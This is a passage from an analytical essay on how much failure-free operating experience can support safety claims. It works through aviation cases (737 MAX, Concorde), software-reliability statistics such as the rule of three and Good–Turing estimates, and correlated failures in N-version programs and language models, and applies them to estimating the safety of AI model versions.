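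Airbus has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since its own aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It also places the 737 MAX in the third generation, although it entered service in 2017, so both MAX crashes count against the older group. Airbus, like Boeing, leaves out the crash of the Air India 787, a fourth-generation aircraft.

These choices affect the size of the gap but probably do not create it. Based on Airbus's totals, fourth-generation jets made about 165 million flights in the ten years to 2025 and had about seven fatal accidents. Third-generation jets made perhaps 140 million flights and had about 20. If the MAX were classed as fourth-generation and the Air India crash were counted, the fourth generation would have about ten fatal accidents and the third about 18, but the fourth generation's rate would still be less than half the third's.

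The way airlines use the two generations may explain part of the remaining difference. Older jets often end up carrying freight, and freight flights have tended to be riskier. In the ten years to 2002, Boeing counted 1.12 fatal or hull-loss accidents per million departures for scheduled passenger flights, and 2.41 for all other operations, which included cargo, charter and training flights. Airlines with new aircraft may also have better training and maintenance. The comparison therefore cannot show precisely how much the technology reduced accidents, but the steep fall in the accidents it was meant to prevent suggests that it had an effect.

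RAND's study of fighters similarly concluded that when a company brings much of its technical experience from an earlier model to a new one, this may improve safety at least as much as a second engine does. That is encouraging for AI developers, who produce new models far more often than aircraft makers do. But the aircraft engineers built their lessons into warning systems and control limits that they could test in the new design. A developer who trains a new model on examples of past failures cannot assume that the lessons have carried over in the same way.

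### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 first carried passengers in 1968. By the end of 2018, versions before the MAX had made well over 200 million departures. Regulators approved the MAX as an addition to the existing type certificate rather than as a new type, so it formally belonged to one of the aircraft families with the most operating experience.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added MCAS, an automatic nose-down system, so that the MAX would handle like its predecessors. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down.

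This happened on a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018. The aircraft, less than a year old, crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar failure, killing 157. The 200 million earlier departures were good evidence about the parts of the 737 that Boeing had kept, but they could not reveal a fault in a function that earlier 737s lacked.

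The family's history may even have made the new function harder to notice. Boeing wanted pilots to move to the MAX with little extra training, and its crew manuals did not describe MCAS before the first crash. Most of what pilots had learned over thousands of hours on older 737s still applied, but they had no way to tell which parts did not. Users of a new AI version can be in the same position when it has the same name and interface as the old one.

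An older model's safety record can sometimes be a good guide to a new variant's. Airbus also fitted new engines to an established family when it made the A320neo, and kept the aircraft under the existing type certificate. Airlines have lost one neo in about 25 million departures. That is only one accident, but so far the neo's record is at least as good as its predecessor's. The two cases differed in what the manufacturers had changed and how well they had checked the changes, which no one could have learned from either family's total of past flights.

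The system for correcting faults produced only a weak remedy after the first MAX crash. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive that revised the flight manual. It told crews how to respond if the aircraft's trim system, through which MCAS worked, kept pushing the nose down. The directive did not change MCAS itself, and the Ethiopian crash came four months later. In the A320 case of 2025, regulators had the suspect software removed before passengers flew on those aircraft again. This stronger response did not depend on more evidence of harm, since it followed a brief loss of altitude, while the 2018 directive followed a crash that killed 189 people.

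Regulators worldwide grounded the MAX in March 2019. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors and could no longer act repeatedly on one false reading, and the FAA allowed US airlines to resume flights in November 2020. By the end of 2025 the repaired aircraft had made about seven million departures without a hull loss. Airlines would have lost about one aircraft at the loss rate of the older 737-600 to -900, so this record is too short to show that the MAX is now safer than its predecessor. But they would have lost more than thirty at the MAX's 2018 rate, so it is very unlikely that the original danger remains. Airlines could gather this evidence because the repaired design stayed in service. A repaired AI version may get more use in a day than those seven million departures, but its developer has to check the repair again in every successor.

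## How much failure-free use is needed to support a safety claim?

By the end of 2025, the repaired 737 MAX had made about seven million departures without a hull loss. How much that proves depends on how likely a less safe aircraft would be to have the same record by luck. That chance is simplest to calculate when the design doesn't change, every failure is noticed, and exposures are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another.

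If the failure probability per exposure is p, the chance of getting through one exposure safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that the record leaves reasonably plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, an assessor who observes n exposures without a failure can claim with 95% confidence that p, the probability of failure per exposure, is no higher than 3/n. If p were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n exposures would be less than one in twenty.

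For 99% confidence, the number of failure-free uses needed is about 4.6, rather than 3, divided by the claimed failure rate. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) applies this to emergency systems such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Engineers need about 4,600 demands without a failure to show that such a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. To show that it fails no more than once in 10,000, they need about 46,000, and engineers ran a test of that size on the protection software of the Sizewell B power station in England.

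For the repaired MAX, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 in seven million, or 0.43 hull losses per million departures. Airlines would need about 19 million departures without a loss to show that the MAX is at least as safe as the older 737-600 to -900 series, which has a rate of 0.16.

### Concorde's clean record

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, flew for three decades without a fatal accident. On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed just after takeoff from Paris, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. Phillips (2000) wrote in *Concord Crash Leads to Misleading Numbers on Aircraft Safety* that, "statistically speaking", the crash turned Concorde from the safest plane on earth to the most dangerous.

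But the few Concordes flew little. Phillips quotes John Purvis, Boeing's former safety chief, saying the fleet had made fewer than 80,000 takeoffs and landings. (Boeing's rate after the crash, 11.64 hull losses per million flights, implies about 86,000.) By the rule of three, 80,000 flights without a crash support an upper limit of about 37 crashes per million. Phillips gives an average of 15.51 hull losses per million flights for the Comet and three other early jets that airlines had already retired. Concorde's perfect record was therefore too short to show that it was safer than the first generation of jets.

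After the crash, *Perception of Risk in the Wake of the Concorde Accident* (2000), an article in the AirSafe Journal, put Concorde's rate at 12.5 fatal events per million flights. That is a third of the upper limit that the crash-free record had supported, so the crash was consistent with the earlier evidence, though it contradicted the common belief that many years without an accident must mean a safe aircraft. According to the article, the world's 737s made more flights every ten days than Concorde had made in its history, and nobody would have called the 737's record remarkable after one month without a crash.

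A rate based on one crash is not very informative either. With one failure in n exposures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n and the corresponding lower limit is about 0.05/n. Concorde had one crash in 80,000 flights, so its true rate could have been anywhere from 0.6 to 59 crashes per million flights. The oldest 737s had a rate of 1.25 per million at the time, and an aircraft with that rate would have about a one in ten chance of at least one crash in 80,000 flights.

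Concorde had never crashed before 2000, but its tyres had failed many times. The *Concorde Accident Report* (2022), by the French air accident investigator BEA, lists 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres. Twelve damaged the wings or fuel tanks, and in six of those a tank was pierced, or about once in every 13,000 flights. After the worst case, at Washington in 1979, a study by the manufacturer found that burst tyres were more likely and more dangerous than engineers had assumed at certification. Regulators ordered stronger wheels and tyres, but after further studies and tests, engineers decided that the underside of the wings did not need protection. In 2000 a metal strip that had fallen from another airliner cut a tyre, and an intense fire broke out under the left wing.

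None of the six earlier punctures had caused a fire. The approximation 3/n is poor for such a small n, but solving (1 − p)⁶ = 0.05 directly gives p = 0.39. On the count alone, as many as 39% of punctures might have led to fires, so six cases were too few to show that punctures were harmless. Engineers could still learn from those cases where to look for danger, which they could not learn from the count of zero crashes.

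### An even chance of lasting as long again

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure probability, but people who rely on a system may also want to know how long it will keep working without failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived an answer for an assessor who starts with no knowledge of the system. They represent this ignorance by treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible at first.

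After n exposures without failure, high failure rates look less plausible than low ones. The weight on each value of p shrinks in proportion to the chance that it would have produced the clean record, which is about e^(−np). The chance that a further m exposures also pass without failure is e^(−mp) for each p. Averaging this over all values of p, using those weights, gives

chance of m more exposures without failure = n/(n + m)

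After n uses without a failure, the chance of another n without one is one half. By this reasoning, Concorde before its crash would have had only an even chance of making another 80,000 flights safely. The result is consistent with the rule of three, since 95% of the probability lies on failure rates below 3/n per use.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that this kind of ignorance is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They therefore ask how confident an assessor would have to be before testing. In their example, a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but engineers can test it for only a thousand. They give two sets of starting beliefs that would lead an assessor to accept the system after a failure-free test. In one, the assessor already gives it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, and in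 the other, 49.9%. The test raises these figures only to 50%, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the assessor's starting beliefs.

Evidence for a safety claim could come from the developer's past products. If n earlier products all succeeded, and the assessor starts with no knowledge of the developer's success rate, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twelve successful releases, the thirteenth would have a 13 in 14 chance of success, or about a 7% chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini think this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

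Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, think this whole approach gives engineers too much confidence. The formulas assume the failure probability is the same on every run. Suppose a program counts its runs with a 16-bit counter and fails when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. An engineer who had watched 65,535 perfect runs would claim a failure probability below one in 20,000, but the next run would be certain to fail.

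Daniels and Tudor would rely more on careful development and mathematical proof. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, they point out that in nearly 30 years under the main aviation standard, no passenger airliner has been lost because software failed to meet its requirements. That record supports their case for good engineering, but it is itself operating experience, and Littlewood distinguishes between knowing that a system has been reliable and being able to say before it enters service that it will be. A proof also needs an exact statement of what the software should do, and nobody has one for open-ended conversation.

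### From flight computers to chatbots

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer to the standard aviation requires, which they took to be no more than one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A computer that just meets this standard fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

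Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli looked at an experiment in which a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as programmers removed its first few faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault is harder to find than the last, and waiting for the 23rd to appear would take 340,000 years.

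They allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in service but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Language models get a similar benefit from having many users at once. A version that handled all of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic for 60 days would have 1.5 × 10¹¹ exposures, by the upper estimate given earlier. If a certain kind of failure never occurred, the rule of three would put its probability per exposure below 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 50 billion. No aircraft type could support such a claim per flight. The A320 family before the neo has made about 190 million departures, and a perfect record would support a limit of only one in 63 million.

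The next table shows how likely a failure is to go unseen during those 60 days, for a version that receives all the traffic and for one that receives a tenth of it.

| Failure probability per exposure | Expected failures, all traffic | Chance of none, all traffic | Chance of none, a tenth of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁹ | 150 | practically zero | 0.00003% |
| 1 in 10¹⁰ | 15 | 0.00003% | 22% |
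| 1 in 10¹¹ | 1.5 | 22% | 86% |
| 1 in 10¹² | 0.15 | 86% | 98.5% |
| 1 in 10¹³ | 0.015 | 98.5% | 99.9% |

A failure that happens once in a billion exposures will almost certainly appear, usually within the first day if the version has all the traffic. One that happens once in a trillion exposures has about an 86% chance (e^(−0.15)) of not appearing during the 60 days.

A risk of one in 10¹² is negligible for any one user, but when a failure could harm thousands of people at once, the total number of failures matters more than the risk per message. Heavy use gives no advantage here, because it lowers the limit on p but also gives the failure more chances to happen. If p is at the rule-of-three limit of 3/n, the next n exposures will contain three failures on average, whether n is 80,000 flights or 150 billion messages.

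Littlewood and Strigini explain that aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. To keep the risk at 10% over the 1.5 × 10¹¹ messages the version would handle, a model would need a failure probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹³ per message. Demonstrating that by use alone would take about 4.5 × 10¹² messages without a failure, which is 30 times the version's total and nearly five years of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic. Aircraft makers have the same difficulty, since they would need 30 fleet lifetimes without a failure. They also have to rely on evidence about the design, and so would an AI developer.

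These figures also assume that someone notices every failure. If people notice only a fraction d of failures, a record that looks clean supports a limit of 3/(d × n) instead of 3/n. If they notice one failure in a thousand, the limit for the version with all the traffic rises from one in 50 billion to one in 50 million. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the model could then fail 50 times a day and still appear to have a perfect record after two months. Butler and Finelli made the related point that, in testing, checking whether an answer is right often takes much longer than producing it.

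Not every exposure tests every kind of failure. In the earlier example, a version with a tenth of the traffic had three billion conversations, including 300,000 about drug doses. If none of those 300,000 went wrong, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous dose advice would be one in 100,000 such conversations, however well the model had handled the rest. Correlation between exposures would loosen all of these limits further.

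### Most faults are rare

A clean record for one kind of failure is little evidence of how many other kinds remain. In 1984 E. N. Adams published an analysis of problem reports for nine large IBM software products, and Littlewood reproduces the results. Adams sorted the faults by how long an average one would take to cause a problem in continuous use. The faults that caused problems most often did so about once every 19 months each, but they made up no more than about 1% of the faults in any product. About a third of the faults would each cause a problem only once in 5,000 years.

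In the first product that Littlewood lists, the 2% of faults that cause failures most often would account for about two thirds of all failures, and the rarest third of faults for less than 1%. Developers who fix the faults that appear first will therefore prevent most failures but leave most of the faults in place.

Suppose the first product had 1,000 faults and its customers used it for a total of 1,000 months. At Adams's rates, about 170 of the faults would have appeared. If the developer noticed and repaired all of them, about 830 would remain, but the failure rate would have fallen by 89%. After 100,000 months of use, only about 65 faults would remain, and the failure rate would be about a thousandth of its original level.

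This supports the argument that heavy use can make up for a short service life. A fault that one customer would encounter once in 5,000 years would appear about twice a year among 10,000 customers. But Adams measured how often faults caused problems, and total harm also depends on how severe each problem is. If one of the remaining 65 faults could cause a disaster, the thousandfold improvement might have removed very little of the danger.

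Developers don't have a table of their undiscovered faults, but they can estimate how much trouble those faults will cause. The method comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a developer has recorded N failures, and F kinds of failure have occurred exactly once, then

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ F/N

This *Good–Turing estimate* works because the developer nearly missed each kind of failure seen only once. If a kind makes up a share s of all failures, the chance of seeing it exactly once in N failures is N × s × (1 − s)^(N−1). The chance that it is missing from the first N failures but is the next one is s × (1 − s)^N. The first expression divided by N is almost the same as the second, so adding up over all kinds gives the formula.

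In the IBM example, if nobody had repaired any faults during the first 1,000 months, customers would have had about 870 failures. About 93 faults would have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 93/870, or 11%. The developer could have calculated this estimate from the failure reports alone, and it matches the share of the failure rate from the 830 unseen faults.

An AI developer could apply the same method to a version's failure reports without knowing how many conversations the version had handled, but the estimate would depend on how analysts sorted the reports. If they used broad categories such as "bad medical advice", few kinds would appear only once and the estimate would be lower than with narrow categories. The method also assumes that the recorded failures are a fair sample of all failures. Automated monitors that search for known problems will rarely record a new kind, so a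 developer who relied on them could get an estimate close to zero while users were still encountering failures that nobody had thought to look for.

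## How many independent trials do billions of conversations contain?

The rule of three treats every exposure as a separate trial, but conversations with a chatbot come in groups. Thousands may come from one person, one company's application or one *prompt template*, a fixed text that software fills in with the details of each request. If the model mishandles one conversation in a group, it will probably mishandle others, so after it handles one well, the next adds little information. The *effective number of independent trials* is the number of independent observations that would give as much information as the correlated ones.

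Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss, because people who live near each other tend to give similar answers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's work of 1965. Suppose n conversations fall into groups of m, each outcome has variance σ², and any two outcomes in the same group have correlation ρ. The variance of a group's total is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², because each conversation contributes its own variance and each pair adds a covariance. That is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance that independent conversations would have, so the effective number is

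n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, every conversation counts as an independent trial, and if ρ is 1, each group counts as a single trial. For rare failures, ρ is roughly the chance that a conversation fails, given that another in its group has failed.

Suppose a version has ten billion conversations, about a third of what ChatGPT would handle in 60 days at its mid-2025 rate if each conversation had five messages. If they come in groups of 10,000 and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is about 1,000, and the ten billion carry about as much information as ten million independent conversations. Each of the million groups counts as about ten trials, and no group can count as more than 1/ρ trials, however large it is. If none of the conversations fails, the upper limit on the failure probability is about 3 in ten million, rather than the 3 in ten billion it would be if all the conversations were independent.

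The result is very sensitive to both numbers:

| Conversations per group | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 billion | 5.0 billion | 920 million |
| 10,000 | 910 million | 99 million | 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 |

Flights are also grouped by airline, route and individual aircraft, so departure counts in aviation statistics overstate the number of independent trials too. The overstatement is probably smaller than for conversations, because no airline flies the same aircraft a million times.

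The discount also depends on what an assessor wants to predict. If the same applications will send the same mix of requests next month, all ten billion conversations help estimate how often the version will fail for them. The lower figure applies to predictions about new users and applications, because the existing ones are only a sample of those that could use the model. Developers usually want both estimates, since customers keep finding new uses for a model.

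### Estimates of the correlation

Researchers have measured ρ in tests of language models, though not for dangerous failures in everyday use. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people models mention by name, gave four models 120 prompts five times each. Answers to the same prompt had a ρ of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested 30 models on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions per underlying rule. A model that got one question right usually got the others for that rule right too, and ρ averaged about 0.9. Each model's answers were therefore equivalent to about 130 independent ones, which widened the margin of error on a typical score from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

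Correlations like these could make a safety test less informative than its size suggests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts without a harmful answer are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. AdvBench, a public test set, has 520 prompts, but Kaur's calculation assumes that the trials are approximately independent. If the 520 prompts were variations on 52 themes, with ten prompts each and a ρ of 0.258, they would count as only 157 independent prompts.

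In ordinary chat the groups may be smaller. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough* (2026) found that users of Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, almost never reuse a prompt. But Arena's visitors write their own prompts, while a company's application may send the same template all day. Two people can also ask for the same dangerous thing in different words, so counting identical prompts would miss some of the correlation.

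Repeating an input that a model already handles well is the extreme case. If a million people ask how long to boil an egg, the first few thousand answers can show whether the model occasionally gets the question wrong, but the rest add very little.

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven small and medium-sized open-weight models to judge whether an answer to a question agreed with a reference answer, and repeated each request ten times. In a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. They estimate that even unlimited repetition would have provided less information than two independent judgments.

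Failures can be redundant in the same way. Suppose someone posts a prompt online that gets past a version's safety training, and 50,000 people try it within an hour. The developer has 50,000 harmful answers to deal with but has learned of only one fault. An analyst who treated those answers as independent events would get a failure rate that looked very precise but depended mainly on whether anyone happened to find that prompt. For this kind of failure, the number of independent trials is closer to the number of people looking for such prompts than to the number of conversations.

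### When a clean record lasts too long

The formula for n_eff requires a value for ρ, which an assessor may not have. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, offer a way to proceed without assuming either independence or a particular correlation. They describe the system by two unknown numbers: x, the chance of failure on any exposure, and λ, the chance that a failure on one exposure is followed by a failure on the next. The chance of n exposures without a failure is then

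(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the exposures are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, either every exposure fails or none does. The chance of a clean record is then 1 − x, however large n is, so a system with a 0.1% chance of failing on any given exposure would have a 99.9% chance of passing a billion tests.

Salako and Zhao imagine an assessor who gives a 5% probability to some kind of positive correlation between test results, and calculate the lowest confidence in the system consistent with the assessor's beliefs. Their example is a nuclear protection system that should fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. As failure-free tests accumulate, this minimum at first rises almost as fast as it would if the tests were independent, but then it peaks and falls towards zero.

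A simplified example shows why. Suppose an assessor considers three possibilities:

- The system is good: it fails once in 100,000 exposures, independently (60% likely).
- The system is bad: it fails once in 1,000 exposures, independently (35%).
- The system is equally bad, but its tests all succeed or fail together (5%).

After 5,000 tests without a failure, the assessor should be 92% confident that the system is good, because a bad system with independent failures would almost certainly have failed by then. After 300,000 tests without a failure, the assessor should be only 37% confident, because even a good system would probably have failed at least once, while the third possibility still predicts a clean record.

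This fall depends on the belief that even a good system must fail eventually. Salako and Zhao report that when the assessor allows that the software may have no relevant faults, preliminary results are much closer to those of the ordinary calculation. The absence of such faults may be plausible for a short shutdown program, but few people would expect it of a chatbot.

They also suggest that a suspiciously clean record might mean the tests were unusually easy or the checks on the answers missed failures. Both are serious possibilities for a chatbot, so a developer whose monitor finds no failures in ten billion conversations should test the monitor before announcing the result.

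Salako and Zhao's model applies only within one version, because it holds the chance of failure constant and so cannot represent an update that removes or adds faults.

### Predicting the next version

Suppose a developer has released k versions and observed n independent exposures of each. The simplest forecast for the next version is the average failure rate of the earlier ones. If the versions' true failure probabilities vary around a common average with variance σ_v², and a single exposure's outcome has variance σ_w² within a version, the variance of the forecast's error is

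σ_v²(1 + 1/k) + σ_w²/(nk)

The variance of the error has three terms. The first, σ_v², arises because the next version will differ from the average. The second, σ_v²/k, arises because the average is estimated from only k versions. The last comes from the limited number of exposures. More conversations reduce only this last term, so even an unlimited number cannot bring the variance below σ_v².

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) shows how large this minimum can be, using unusually complete data on separate programs. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.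 Six programs never failed. The average program failed about 700 times, and the worst failed 9,656 times, about half of all the failures.

Lee and Eckhardt (1987), in *The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions*, calculated from these data that the tests had measured the average failure rate of the 27 programs with a standard error of about 6 failures per million. They stressed that this precision did not extend to programs by other programmers. The published failure counts give a standard deviation between programs of about 1,900 per million, so a forecast for a 28th student's program would typically be wrong by about that much, and another billion tests of the first 27 would hardly have improved it.

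When each program has been tested many times, the old record is equivalent to σ_w² ÷ (σ_v²(1 + 1/k)) trials of the new program. For rare failures, σ_w² is close to the average failure rate, here 0.0007. Since σ_v² is about 0.0000035, the 27 million test runs gave an assessor about as much information about a 28th program as 190 tests of that program would have.

AI versions from one developer may differ much less than these students' programs did. If the standard deviation of the versions' failure rates equals their average rate p, the old record is worth about 1/p trials of the new version, which is the number that would produce one failure on average.

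The spread between versions is also hard to estimate from only a few. Without the worst program, the standard deviation in Knight and Leveson's data would have been about 550 failures per million tests instead of 1,900. Someone who picked ten of the 27 programs at random would have had a 63% chance of missing that one and might have concluded that the students' work was fairly consistent. A developer with ten good releases could likewise be underestimating how much its releases vary.

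### Separately written programs fail together

Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to test *N-version programming*, a method for making software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If the programs fail independently, two will rarely fail on the same input.

But two or more of the students' programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If their failures were independent, about 126 would be expected. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed. Programs from both universities made the same mistakes. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results at the limited precision the program used. About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

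The programmers were students and the programs were short, so the effect may be a different size in industrial software. But more experience did not obviously help, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why this should happen. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on input x. This measures how difficult the input is. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, in proportion to how often they occur, gives

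chance that both fail = p² + variance of θ

where p is the average failure probability. The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally difficult. Suppose programs fail on one input in a thousand on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together once in a million inputs. If 1% of inputs defeat a tenth of programmers and the rest defeat nobody, p is still one in a thousand, but the programs fail together once in 10,000. The programmers need not have copied each other or studied together for this to happen.

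Deliberate differences in how programs are developed can reduce shared failures. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that teams with different methods may find different inputs hard, and that their programs could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. The differences probably need to be substantial, because Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in the development environment would do little to reduce shared faults. Assessors also can't easily allow for the correlation that remains, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, report that researchers have found no simple way to set an upper limit on it.

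Correlated programs can still be of some use as checks on each other. Lee and Eckhardt calculated that majority votes among three of the students' programs would fail one-nineteenth as often as single programs did. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement could have been several hundredfold.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to agents running 23 models from several companies and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. The agents did better than the students, since 27 of the 48 programs never failed in a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

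One mistake seems to account for most of these cases. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. In each of the three languages, two or more programs failed together on exactly 419 inputs, and many of the failing programs had identical lists of failures. Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a threefold improvement, compared with a nineteenfold improvement for the students. Ron and colleagues tested only one specification and ran each combination of agent, model and language once, so the exact ratio could easily change.

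### Different language models share mistakes

Language models from different companies also tend to give the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

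The last result gives reason to doubt that progress will make models' failures more independent. But shared errors need not mean that the models have the same defect. They may get the same question wrong because a wrong answer is especially plausible or because the question itself is flawed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible reasons why four models all got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong.

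Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for the attraction of particular wrong answers. They compared 38 models on ten sets of questions and scored each pair on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The average score was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike in structure and 0.086 for the least alike. These figures are much lower than the raw 60%, but the correction removes the effect of misconceptions that all models share, which are one reason to worry about correlation. The 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model belongs to 37 of them, so Tieman and Markou based their margins of error on models instead of pairs.

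Correlated errors can make a majority vote among models less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), 15 models gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time when they were wrong. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to solve 224 programming problems and simulated votes among the resulting programs. Voting among five programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and voting among five from the same model achieved 24%. The failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, which matters for safety because dangerous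 failures often occur in unusual conditions. But the researchers left out problems that most programs solved or most failed, so the percentages might be different for a more typical set of tasks.

### Twenty versions may count as two

A developer's successive versions are likely to share training data, methods and staff, so the outcome of one release partly predicts the next. If any two versions have correlation r, then k of them count as

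k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent trials of the developer's process. This is the formula for conversations again, with all the versions in one group. At r = 0.5, twenty versions count as 1.9. A thousand would still count as slightly less than two, because the limit is 1/r.

Correlation between releases weakens the inference from a run of good ones. On the assumptions described earlier, a developer with twelve successes had an estimated 13 in 14 chance of another. At r = 0.5, the twelve count as only 1.85 independent trials. Putting that number into the same formula, which is a rough use of it, raises the estimated chance of failure from 7% to 26%.

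Correlation has the opposite effect on forecasts for the next version. If the versions share part of what makes them better or worse than a typical product of such a process, and the next one shares it too, only the remaining differences cause errors. With plenty of exposures, the variance of the error falls from σ_v²(1 + 1/k) to (1 − r)σ_v²(1 + 1/k). For twenty versions, the two effects are:

| Correlation between versions, r | Variance of error in predicting the next version | Independent trials of the process | Limit with any number of versions |
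|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 σ_v² | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.95 σ_v² | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 σ_v² | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 σ_v² | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A developer that changes little between versions can pool their operating records to predict how the next one will behave, but it has barely tested whether its process would produce safe models under different conditions. If it makes each version very different, it tests the process more often but learns less about the next model. It cannot treat twenty versions as similar enough to pool and also count them as twenty independent successes.

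The benchmark studies do not give a value for r, because they measure whether two models get the same questions wrong, not whether versions tend to be better or worse than expected together. The value of r may also differ between kinds of failure, since versions could share a weakness to one type of misleading prompt but make unrelated errors in arithmetic. Still, an r of zero is hard to defend for one developer's versions, because the studies show that even models from competing companies share mistakes.

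The final table applies these formulas to a developer that has released twenty versions, each with ten billion conversations in groups of 10,000. It assumes that ρ is 0.1, r is 0.5, and the average failure probability is one in a million, with a standard deviation between versions that is also one in a million. These values are illustrative.

| Question | Raw count | Effective count | Would more conversations help? |
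|---|---|---|---|
| How safe is the current version? | 10 billion conversations with it | 10 million independent conversations | Yes, if they come from new users and applications |
| How safe will the next version be? | 200 billion conversations with earlier versions | As informative as 1.9 million independent conversations with the new version | Hardly at all |
| How good is the developer's process? | 20 releases | 1.9 independent releases | No, except by making each release's outcome clearer |

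## Which failures take time to appear, however many people use the system?

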